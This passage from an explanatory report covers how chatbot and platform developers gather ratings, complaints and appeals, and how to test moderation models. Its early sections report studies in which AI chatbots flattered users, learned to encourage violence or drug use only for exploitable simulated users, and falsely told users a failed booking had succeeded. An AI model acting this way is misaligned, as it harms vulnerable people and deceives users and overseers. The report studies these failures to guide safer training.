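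Users also give feedback in their follow-up messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two collections of chatbot conversations and found that negative feedback was frequent in later turns and positive feedback was rare. The prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random prompts. This may be because people who ask for something harmful are pleased when they get it.

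The design of a feedback form affects which complaints developers receive. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. When a product offered a list of problems to choose from, the list always included quality issues such as accuracy and tone, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content.

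They also gave 13 eBay users an imaginary problem and watched them try to report it. The participants readily used the thumbs to rate an unhelpful answer, but some of those with a more serious problem first looked for a reporting option or customer support instead. This was a very small test in an online shop, but it suggests that a developer who trains only on thumbs ratings may miss some of the most serious complaints.

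These studies provide more evidence about which conversations get ratings than about which people give them. A developer therefore can't assume that an affected group rates as often as everyone else or prefers the same answers. Frik and colleagues cite a survey of 1,500 people from 75 countries in which average scores hid the preferences of minority groups.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later. (Sycophancy is the field's word for telling people what they want to hear.)

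The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the new reward, together with changes involving ChatGPT's memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't report a test of the thumbs reward alone, so outsiders can't tell how much of the failure it caused.

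Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their hands-on tests didn't explicitly cover sycophancy, though, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before release. Its other evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the model, which it later called "the wrong call".

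The A/B test was a weak check for this fault. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test partly measured what the new reward had encouraged. A model that had learned to get thumbs up by agreeing with people would score well on both the reward and the test.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The full rollback started on Monday and took about a day.

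In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might reduce flattery that people tire of, but it would do less in the medicine example, where most users would stay satisfied with the reassuring answer even in the long term. In its later account, OpenAI made the stronger promise to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when the A/B tests look good.

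### Why Meta stopped short of rewarding user signals

CharacterFlywheel is Meta's process for improving the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model. The main reward came from a separate model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the chat, add a heart, give a thumbs up, give a thumbs down or write a comment.

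In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs up agreed well with the main reward model. But the team found models of user signals unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning because they had four biases a chatbot could exploit.

One problem is delayed feedback. Users often skip the thumbs up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so the reward model learns to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. In the medicine example, asking "Which medicine is it?" might prevent the harm but earn no rating. Users also tend to click thumbs up as a conversation ends, when flattery and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues say this ending bias reproduces the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

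The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict ratings by recognising the activity, without judging the answer. The last bias, confounding context, arises because a rating partly reflects how the user already felt. Someone who has had five good answers might give a thumbs up to a dangerous sixth. As a result, the reward model gives too much weight to the mood of earlier messages and too little to the latest answer.

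The release of version 12 failed, with engagement among active users falling by 2.9% in the A/B test. A reward model based on user traffic scored the new version's answers above the old version's 70.7% of the time, when 50–65% was usual. A reward model based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The paper attributes the fall in engagement to over-optimising the reward model and does not single out thumbs ratings. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

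Meta kept the predictions of whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs up, but reduced their role. The chatbot writes several answers to a real prompt, the predictions help rank them, and the best become training examples. This makes the chatbot less likely to learn to exploit weaknesses in the predictions, because training doesn't repeatedly adjust it to raise the score.

The paper measures success by engagement, so its results don't show that the annotators' reward made the characters safer. Meta relied on separate classifiers, human review and adversarial testing for safety.

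### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot might learn if thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were its main reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to be safe. Over several rounds, they retrained it on ratings of its answers from other language models that played the users.

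When every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like chats, the chatbot encouraged violence and drug use because the users rewarded it for supporting what they already wanted to do. In another setting, where a booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable. The chatbot learned to recognise them from details in their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, while it treated the other users properly. The exploitable users gave a thumbs up to the answers that harmed them, so even a perfect system for collecting complaints would have received none from them.

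Two obvious remedies did not work reliably. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on standard benchmarks but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy chats, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of making one, which is harder to detect.

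The study used models that are small by current standards and had no real users. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users exploitable. The study is good evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but it can't show how often training on real ratings would do so.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot can't tell which users want approval. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the reactions of simulated users. They varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from none to half. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, using the community's verdicts as the correct answers.

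Before training, the model told 34% of the people who were at fault that they weren't in the wrong. Training raised that figure by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 percentage points of approval-seekers in the training mix, and left it about the same when there were none. After training with approval-seekers, the model could still distinguish people at fault from the others as well as before, but it was more likely to tell people in both groups that they weren't in the wrong.

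Asking for honesty made almost no difference. The rate rose by 11 points among people at fault who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't ask. Ratings from people who want approval can therefore worsen the answers other people get. When the simulated users' goals were visible in training, the model mostly targeted the approval-seekers, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It sided with at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault.

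Zhang and colleagues also tested publicly released models that other teams had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable models sided more often than their base models with people who were at fault and had asked for honesty. This is weaker evidence because the models also differ from their base models in other ways.

### Separating liking from willingness to respond

A developer who doesn't want to treat silence as dislike has to estimate what the silent users thought. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called ImplicitRM. Like positive-unlabelled learning for classifiers, it treats an item without a positive label as possibly positive.

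Their main example is copying. People often copy a good factual answer but seldom copy a friendly remark, however much they like it. The method treats a copy as the product of two hidden facts, each of which is 0 or 1:

copied = liked × willing to respond

This creates four groups, and the developer can identify only the first.

| Group | Liked | Willing to respond | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
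| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

One model, the reward model, estimates the chance p that the user liked an answer. A second model estimates the chance t that the user was willing to respond. If the user didn't copy the answer, its chances of belonging to the last three groups are

- negative and active: (1 − p) × t / (1 − pt)
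- positive and passive: p × (1 − t) / (1 − pt)
- negative and passive: (1 − p) × (1 − t) / (1 − pt)

If p is 0.6 and t is 0.3, these come to 15%, 51% and 34%.

Each model is then trained on its own version of the cross-entropy loss, with these probabilities as labels. For the uncopied answer, the reward model's label is a 51% probability that the user liked it, whereas the usual method would have labeled it disliked. The second model's label is a 15% probability that the user is willing to respond. For a copied answer, both labels are 1. After each update, the method recalculates the probabilities from the new estimates and repeats.

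Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of AI answers. They converted the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer, the overall scores in UltraFeedback and the harm severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF into yes-or-no labels. They hid some of the positive labels in training and measured how well each method predicted the true labels of other answers. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

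| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating a lack of feedback as dislike. Several older methods also avoid this, and ImplicitRM is modestly better than the best of them. Some competing methods had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

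The team also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train chatbots. On HarmBench, a set of attempts to elicit harmful answers, one chatbot scored 84% for safety when trained with the reward model that counted silence as dislike, 91% with the best competing reward model and 93% with ImplicitRM. The judge, another language model, counted every refusal as safe, so the test couldn't show whether a chatbot had also learned to refuse harmless requests.

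### What the method can't learn from silence

The paper proves that the reward model's objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective the developer would have if it knew what every user liked. But the proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct. Those probabilities come from p and t, so the guarantee holds only if the method has already found the right values of p and t.

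The developer can't determine p, the chance that a user likes an answer, and t, the chance that a user who likes it will copy it, from the records alone, because the chance of a copy depends only on their product. If users copy a kind of answer 18% of the time, p could be 0.6 and t 0.3, or the other way round. Repeating the calculation just returns the starting values. With p at 0.6, the average label for liking is 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.51, which is 0.6 again. With p at 0.3 and t at 0.6, it is 0.3 again. Exchanging the two models' estimates doesn't change the fit, so the developer can't tell from the data which model has learned liking and which has learned willingness to copy.

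Some methods learn a classifier's capture rate from fewer features than they use to learn the harm, but ImplicitRM gives both of its models the same features. Its good results must therefore come partly from something other than the likelihood, such as the starting values or the network's design, and a developer can't count on these working as well on other data.

The experiments are also easier than real life, because the researchers simulated who responds. They based the chance of a response on the true label and then hid positive labels at random, so every liked answer was equally likely to have a recorded reaction. The simulation leaves out the problem in the paper's own example, where people copy some kinds of good answer much more often than others.

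In the PKU-SafeRLHF test, the simulated users reacted positively only to the safer answers. But a real person who asks for help harassing someone may well copy the harmful answer. ImplicitRM would then correctly learn that such users like harmful answers, and a chatbot trained on that reward would give more harmful answers.

### Recasting it for complaints

The same idea applies to complaints if harm takes the place of liking:

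complaint = harmful × willing to complain

In the medicine example, 2% of the reassuring answers are harmful and 3% of the people harmed complain, so the company gets six complaints per 10,000 answers. If it knew both rates, it would give each answer without a complaint a 1.94% chance of being harmful. Over 9,994 such answers, that adds up to 194 harmful ones, which together with the six complaints makes the correct total of 200. If the company instead assumed that everyone who didn't complain was satisfied, it would count only six harmful answers.

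But six complaints per 10,000 would also fit a harm rate of 0.06% with everyone complaining, or a rate of 6% with only 1% complaining. A fairly small audit could distinguish these. If doctors judged a random 1,000 of the reassuring answers, they would expect to find about 20 dangerous ones at the true rate of about 2%, one at most at 0.06%, and 60 at 6%. The audit works only if the conversations contain enough for the doctors to recognise the danger, such as the name of the medicine.

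Complaints are also less reliable than copies. ImplicitRM assumes that every positive reaction is genuine, and Wang and colleagues leave mistakes such as accidental clicks to later work. A thumbs down may only mean the answer was dull, so someone has to review it before it counts as evidence of harm. The other two steps of the capture rate therefore apply as well.

If reviewers wrongly dismiss complaints from one group, the method will treat those cases as if no one had complained. It may then estimate that the group is unwilling to complain, when its members did complain and the company rejected their complaints. Keeping dismissed complaints as a separate category would prevent this error.

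### Keeping safety out of the average

The company needs to separate safety complaints from dissatisfaction, but users shouldn't have to understand the difference to complain. When Frik and colleagues added a flag beside the thumbs, some participants didn't know how it differed from a thumbs down. A better design might keep the thumbs and offer "dangerous or harmful" among the first choices after a thumbs down. Some participants looked for a reporting option in the menu, so there should be one there too, and both routes should lead to the same safety review. The form should let people choose more than one problem, because an answer can be both inaccurate and dangerous.

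Separate complaints can still get lost if the developer later combines everything into one score. In the medicine example, the reassuring answer scores 0.98 for satisfaction and 0.98 for safety (the share of users not harmed), while the cautious answer scores 0.70 and 1.00. A weighted sum favours the reassuring answer unless safety has more than 14 times the weight of satisfaction. The developer could avoid guessing the weight by rewarding satisfaction only among answers that pass a safety check. For the needless goodbyes, Han and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness.

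Ratings are more useful for finding answers that people should review. The two medicine answers received 96 thumbs down in total, few enough for reviewers to check every case. Reviewers would find six dangerous answers, and a search for similar conversations could lead to the other 194 people who received the same advice. The fact that only 3% of the people harmed complained matters much less for this purpose.

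Reviewers should also read some highly rated answers, because exploitable users may praise the answers that harm them. Users' follow-up messages can help too. *Reading Between the Lines* scored the sentiment of these messages and could assess about 67% of conversations, compared with 2% using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Irritated replies are a reasonable way to choose which conversations to read, though they are a poor measure of harm. Reviewers still need a random sample of unrated conversations to find harm that produces no reaction.

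Finally, the developer needs a safety test that doesn't depend on ratings. Both Williams and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found changes that standard benchmarks largely missed. Zhang and colleagues detected the shift by separately testing responses to people who were at fault and people who weren't, with and without a request for honesty. A medical version could ask about stopping various medicines, some safe to stop and some not, and count how often the chatbot gives each kind of user dangerous reassurance. The test should include conversations like those in the training data, because a chatbot may behave badly only with users it identifies as susceptible.

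The labels in such a test have to be better than the labels in training. When Nie and colleagues tested one of their reward models on single annotators' choices, it seemed to have learned nothing, because its accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training. On cases where three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. A safety test that kept only unanimous cases, however, would leave out harms that only some reviewers recognise. It would be better to keep the disputed cases and have specialists and people from the affected group discuss them.

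The developer shouldn't use the test to train the chatbot or to choose the reward weights, because the chatbot could then improve its score without becoming safer. A bad result also has to be grounds for stopping a release, which the testers' doubts about GPT-4o were not.

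## Running reports, appeals and retraining so that errors surface

Audits find some errors, but they happen every few months, while a platform decides on reports every day. The platform therefore also needs everyday rules for handling reports that help it find errors, from the form a user fills in to the release of the next model.

### Let people explain a report, and tell them the outcome

The woman who received the front-door message could have told the reviewer why it was a threat if the reporting form had included a text box.

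*Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) tested such a text box in a survey of 2,936 US adults. Each participant chose one of seven rule-breaking posts and reported it through one of 54 simulated forms, assigned at random. The forms differed in how detailed their list of categories was and in whether they showed the platform's guidelines, had a text box, or said that a person or software would review the report.

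Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the form let them fully express their objections. The average was 5.67 with the text box and 4.94 without it. Showing the guidelines raised the rating for transparency from 5.15 to 5.33, or to 5.44 when the guidelines included examples. Saying who would review the report made no clear difference. The text box made reporting slightly more demanding (3.86 against 3.66) but didn't change how likely participants said they were to use the form again.

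The participants weren't victims and nobody reviewed their reports, so the experiment can't show whether explanations lead to better decisions. Asking for explanations could also discourage people from reporting. If explanations raised the uphold rate for group B from 60% to 72%, B's capture rate would rise from 6% to 7.2%. That gain would disappear if the extra effort cut B's reporting rate from 20% to 16.7%. Making the explanation box optional avoids most of that risk.

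Ninety participants wanted to choose more than one category. This matters when reviewers check a report only under the rule the user picked, as happened with the Polish post. The form should accept several categories, and reviewers should be able to enforce any rule that the reported content breaks.

Long forms stop some users from reporting at all. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram lacked simple ways to report illegal content and effective ways to challenge decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, the Commission found unnecessary steps and "dark patterns", designs that confuse or discourage users.

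Meta has since promised changes. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made them binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the notice *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20. They will be able to pick a common category such as fraud instead of giving a legal explanation, and Meta will remove prompts urging them to consult a lawyer first.

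A platform can look for similar obstacles by logging how many people open the form and leave without sending it, broken down by language and type of harm. It should also let people report related items together, because someone who needs a separate form for each of 50 advertisements from one scammer will probably give up after a few. On 3 December 2026, the Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had failed to provide adequate tools for reporting scam advertisements, and suggested making it easy to report them in large numbers.

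Meta has also committed to adding a text box to appeals and letting users attach up to three files. Under the Digital Services Act, people who report content can use this appeals process, as can those who post it. If Meta dismissed the woman's report, she could therefore attach the earlier messages to her appeal, and the second reviewer would have more information than the first.

Users also want to hear the outcome of their reports. Requests for notices and timely review were the largest group of suggestions in Shim and Jhaver's survey, at 29%. EU law requires platforms to tell people who report content about the decision and how to contest it. The accounting firm KPMG found that 43% of the 2024/2025 audit reports on platforms gave a negative opinion on this duty, more than on any other. A useful notice would name the rule the platform applied and say whether a person looked at the report,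 so that the reporter knows what to add in an appeal.

### Review some reports whatever their score

If software closes every low-scored report and nobody reads them, the platform can't learn that a score was wrong. The platform can find these errors by reserving a fixed share of reviews for randomly chosen reports, including those the software has closed.

In the first half of 2025, software processed 221,631 of YouTube's 741,820 legal notices without human involvement, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). Processing can mean either removing the content or closing the notice, so this is an upper limit on automatic closures.

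A system that relies on user reports can miss harm that nobody reports. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, 2026) studied Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. They judged 1,000 random posts from 2025 and found 27 harmful ones. Bluesky had labelled six of these, all with labels that software usually applies. It had labelled none of the other kinds of harm in the sample, which are left to human moderators, who mostly see what users report. The sample is small and the researchers judged the posts themselves, but a platform that reviewed only reported posts would produce the same pattern.

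Singh and colleagues also looked for images that Bluesky's software had missed. They collected 336 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones and ran them through the public version of Bluesky's rules. Among the posts that the rules also let through, they judged 36 harmful. In 22 of these, a relevant score was between 0.55 and the threshold for a label. In the other 14, no relevant score came close to its threshold. A team that rechecked only near misses would have overlooked those 14, or 39% of the harmful posts, which is a good reason to sample from the whole range of scores.

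The size of the random share determines how soon the platform notices a new problem. Suppose software closes 10,000 reports a week and reviewers judge a random 100 of them. If a new kind of abuse makes up 1% of the closures, the reviewers have a 63% chance of seeing at least one case in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. If it makes up only 0.1%, the four-week chance falls to 33%.

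As in an audit, these reviews should be blind, and the platform should store each report's chance of selection, here 1 in 100. To free up 100 reviews, the platform skips only the lowest-ranked reports it would otherwise have read, so the most urgent ones still get a reviewer.

### Let successful appeals reopen every copy

One mistake can affect thousands of posts if software repeats it. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes what happened to a cartoon that a Facebook user in Colombia posted in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. The cartoon was based on the national police crest and showed three officers with batons kicking and beating a person on the ground, above the words "Baton and Kick" in Spanish.

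Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have judged. Its software converts each image into a string of data called a hash and acts on posts that match. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters a bank of this kind, but this didn't prevent the error.

Meta's software removed the cartoon in January 2022, 16 months after the user posted it. Only three people had viewed it and nobody had reported it. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, on violence and incitement.

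Meta had also removed other copies. Users appealed against 215 of the removals, and reviewers agreed in 210 of the appeals (98%) that the cartoon was harmless, yet it stayed in the bank. The successful appeals alerted Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, but Meta still hadn't removed the image from the bank a month later, when the Board asked about the case.

After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the post and reversed the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts. Meta didn't let the Board publish the total number of removals, so outsiders can't tell what share of the affected users appealed.

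The Board made three recommendations: reassess banked images that attract many successful appeals, limit the time this takes, and publish the error rate for each policy. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, accepts the first in part. Meta said it would proceed gradually because no single team runs all the banks. For some established banks, staff already pull out items with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review.

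Meta also expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on a group of matching items for another review once a small number of appeals have succeeded and the ratio of successful to failed appeals is high enough. Meta didn't give either threshold. A breaker that required five successes, making up at least half of all appeals, would have tripped by the cartoon's tenth appeal at the latest.

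Meta declined to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that figures for one part of the system could mislead because a later step may fix an earlier mistake. That is a reasonable caution about reading the figures, but in this case the later step caught the mistake 210 times without fixing its source.

The cartoon was a false positive, but image banks can also spread wrongful dismissals. Meta also banks images that reviewers have judged harmless, so that its software ignores them. If an abusive image entered one of these banks after a wrongful dismissal, the software could ignore every copy. That error would be harder to notice than a false positive, because the people an image harms may not know that anyone reviewed it. A circuit breaker for these banks should trip after only one or two successful reporter appeals or audit findings.

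Removing the item from a bank is only part of the repair. After any reversal, the platform should find everything that depended on the old decision.

| Where the old decision persists | What the platform should do |
|---|---|
| Matching copies | Pause automatic action and review them |
| Earlier reports and appeals about the item | Reopen them and tell the people who complained |
| Training and test sets | Change the label in every version still in use |
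| Stored cases and the thresholds based on them | Correct the cases and recalculate the thresholds |
| Records of reporters' accuracy | Remove any penalty for the dismissed report |
| Models trained on the old label | Test them on the item and on similar ones |

Correcting a false label everywhere it was used requires a permanent identifier for each item, a list of the items in each dataset and a record of which dataset each model used. Without these, an engineer might correct the label in the main database but leave it wrong in a copy that another team made for training.

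Text needs more care than images. "Nice new front door" is harmless in most conversations, so if the woman's appeal succeeds, reviewers should check the sender's other messages rather than relabel every message with those words. Retraining can usually wait for the next scheduled round, since one label among millions will barely change a model. If the current model still misses a whole group of corrected items, the team has a reason to retrain sooner.

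### Wait for corrections before retraining

A training set holds the labels as they were on the day engineers copied them, and some corrections arrive weeks later. Singh and colleagues examined 206,724 labels that Bluesky had withdrawn from posts. The median time from a post's creation to the label's withdrawal was 44 to 47 days for spam labels and general warnings, 12 to 15 days for "rude" and "intolerant", 3.4 days for "sexual" and 21 hours for "self-harm".

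These times include any delay before Bluesky applied the label. The delay hardly matters for spam and warnings, because the median label arrived within ten seconds of the post. But the median "rude" label arrived after 8.4 days and the median "intolerant" label after 13, so many corrections to those labels may have come soon after Bluesky applied them.

Suppose that, of the wrong labels a platform will eventually correct, half are still wrong after 45 days, a quarter after 90 days, and so on. If engineers train on posts from the last 90 days, 54% of those labels will still be wrong in the training set. If they use posts 90 to 180 days old, the figure drops to 14%.

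Waiting also means that the model learns about new slang and scams later. A team can take most of its data from older posts and have a panel judge a smaller set of recent ones. It should also rebuild the training set from the current labels each time, because an old file will still contain errors that people have corrected since.

Bluesky's public data cover only labels it applied and later withdrew. A dismissed report leaves no label, so the data can't show how long a wrongful dismissal takes to correct. The Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to appeal, so some corrections will arrive after any practical waiting period ends. The platform can still include them in the next round of retraining.

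### Guard against false reports without presuming them

A platform that takes complaints more seriously may also encourage false ones. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes continued abuse of the US copyright takedown system, increasingly with the help of AI. People can also organise mass reporting against members of affected groups.

The main protection is to let a report trigger a review but never decide the label. If 1,000 accounts report one post, the platform should log every report, review the post once and hide the number of reports from the reviewer. It can use that number to decide how soon to review the post, but this gives organised groups some power to push other people's reports down the queue. When the platform picks its random share of posts for review, it should therefore count each post once, however many reports it received, as in an audit.

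Organised complaints can be valid. The Slovak and Polish campaign groups, for example, succeeded at Appeals Centre Europe. There is also evidence that ordinary users report accurately. Kayes and colleagues found in 2015 that human monitors had judged most flags valid on Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site that has since closed. That result may not apply to a large platform today, where people can file false reports to help a political campaign.

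Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports and appeals from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, after first warning them. The platform has to consider how many unfounded submissions the person made, what share of their total submissions these were, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. Under the Act's preamble, a submission is "manifestly" unfounded if a layperson could tell that it is unfounded without any real analysis.

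An ordinary dismissal doesn't meet that standard, because reviewers also dismiss reports when the evidence is unclear. But a reviewer who sees only the words "Nice new front door" might well consider a report about them manifestly unfounded. Before suspending a reporter, the platform should ask for context on at least some of their reports.

The published numbers on suspensions are easy to misread because "complaints" are appeals against a platform's decisions, while reports of illegal content are called "notices". Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the large platforms' official filings for the second half of 2025. The platforms made 1,654,304 suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, 1,516,915 of them by YouTube, but only 438 for manifestly unfounded notices.

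YouTube's 1.5 million suspensions therefore raise a question about how it treats appeals, but they don't indicate a flood of false reports. YouTube received or decided about 7 million appeals in the same period, or 4.6 for every suspension. The filings are the first on a common EU template, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), so they can't be compared with earlier figures in the same format.

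The 438 suspensions also don't prove that false reports are rare. Platforms may close false reports without suspending anyone, and the figure leaves out ordinary flags under a platform's own rules. Legal notices also differ from the reports that matter most here. In the first half of 2025, 57% of YouTube's notices concerned copyright and only about 1% hate and harassment.

### Weight reporters by audited outcomes

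Some platforms will still want to give more weight to reliable reporters. To avoid the feedback loop that a score based on past dismissals creates, the platform can audit a random sample of a person's reports, including those that software closed, and count only what the auditors find. One simple version is

weight = (5 + audited reports found valid) ÷ (10 + reports audited)

This treats everyone as if they started with ten audited reports, five of them valid. The table compares it with the share of a person's reports that the platform upheld.

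| Reporter | Share upheld | Audit result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| New user | None yet | No audit | 0.50 |
| Member of B who filed 10 valid reports | 30% | 10 of 10 valid | 0.75 |
| User with 20 dismissed reports | 0% | No audit | 0.50 |
| Member of a group that filed 100 false reports | 0% | 0 of 40 valid | 0.10 |

As expected from the running example, software closed five of the ten reports from the member of B, and reviewers upheld three of the other five. The old score would rank this person below a new user. The third reporter may be careless or may be reporting a harm that reviewers don't recognise, so the weight given to their reports doesn't change until someone checks.

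The platform needs to audit only frequent reporters, because everyone else can keep the starting weight. A reporter's weight should affect only how soon their reports are reviewed, and even the lowest-weighted reporter's reports should have some chance of review. Otherwise, someone who once filed false reports could later receive real threats, report them, and have no one review the report.

Organised groups can get around low weights by opening new accounts. Limiting how many reports from a new account get priority each day is a better defence than giving every new account a low starting weight, which would also penalise victims who have just joined. The daily limit would rarely affect someone reporting a single harasser.

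### What to check before release

Before a new classifier replaces the current one, the team should test both on the same messages. These should include an audit sample, with results reported separately for each affected group, a set of valid reports that the platform once dismissed, and a large set of harmless messages. In this invented example, the audit sample contains 200 abusive messages aimed at group A and 200 aimed at group B.

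| Test | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of A caught | 80% | 88% |
| Abuse of B caught | 60% | 52% |
| Once-dismissed valid reports caught | 30% | 45% |
| Harmless messages flagged | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Both models catch 70% of the abuse across the two groups combined, so a team that looked only at the total would see no harm in releasing the new one. Comparing the models message by message is a better way to check whether the drop from 60% to 52% in group B is noise than comparing the percentages, because each model's figure for B has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the new model misses 20 messages that the current one catches, and catches only 4 that the current one misses, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The team should also read those 20 messages, because they may have something in common, such as a dialect or a kind of threat.

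The once-dismissed reports, which come from audits and successful reporter appeals, show whether the new model repeats the platform's known mistakes. They don't represent all abuse, so a score of 45% doesn't mean that the model catches 45% of it. Engineers must keep the reported messages out of the training data, along with near copies and other messages from the same senders. Messages that are threatening only because of their history belong in a separate set. A model that scores single messages can't fairly be expected to catch them, but the team can check that the software doesn't automatically close reports about them.

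A model can also catch more abuse by flagging more of everything. Suppose a group receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are abusive. A new model raises the share of abuse caught from 40% to 70%, and the share of harmless messages flagged from 0.1% to 0.5%. It catches 300 more abusive messages but flags 396 more harmless ones, and the share of flagged messages that are abusive falls from 80% to 59%. That may be acceptable if reviewers check the flagged messages, but not if software deletes them. The team should break down false positives by who wrote the message as well as whom it concerns, because a model that has learned to flag slurs may penalise members of the group those slurs target for using them among themselves.

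The team should write down its grounds for holding a model back before it sees the results, and someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should apply them. Reasonable grounds would be that

- the new model misses clearly more abuse of any affected group than the current one;
- it misses a severe threat that the current model catches;
- it flags too many harmless messages written by, or aimed at, any group; or
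- the sample for a group is too small to tell.

By the first of these, the model in the table shouldn't replace the current one. But it catches more of the abuse aimed at A, so holding it back would mean missing some of that abuse. The platform could run both models and send reviewers anything that either one flags. That would catch at least 88% of the abuse of A and 62% of the abuse of B. It could also double the number of harmless messages in the queue, so the platform would need enough reviewers to read them.
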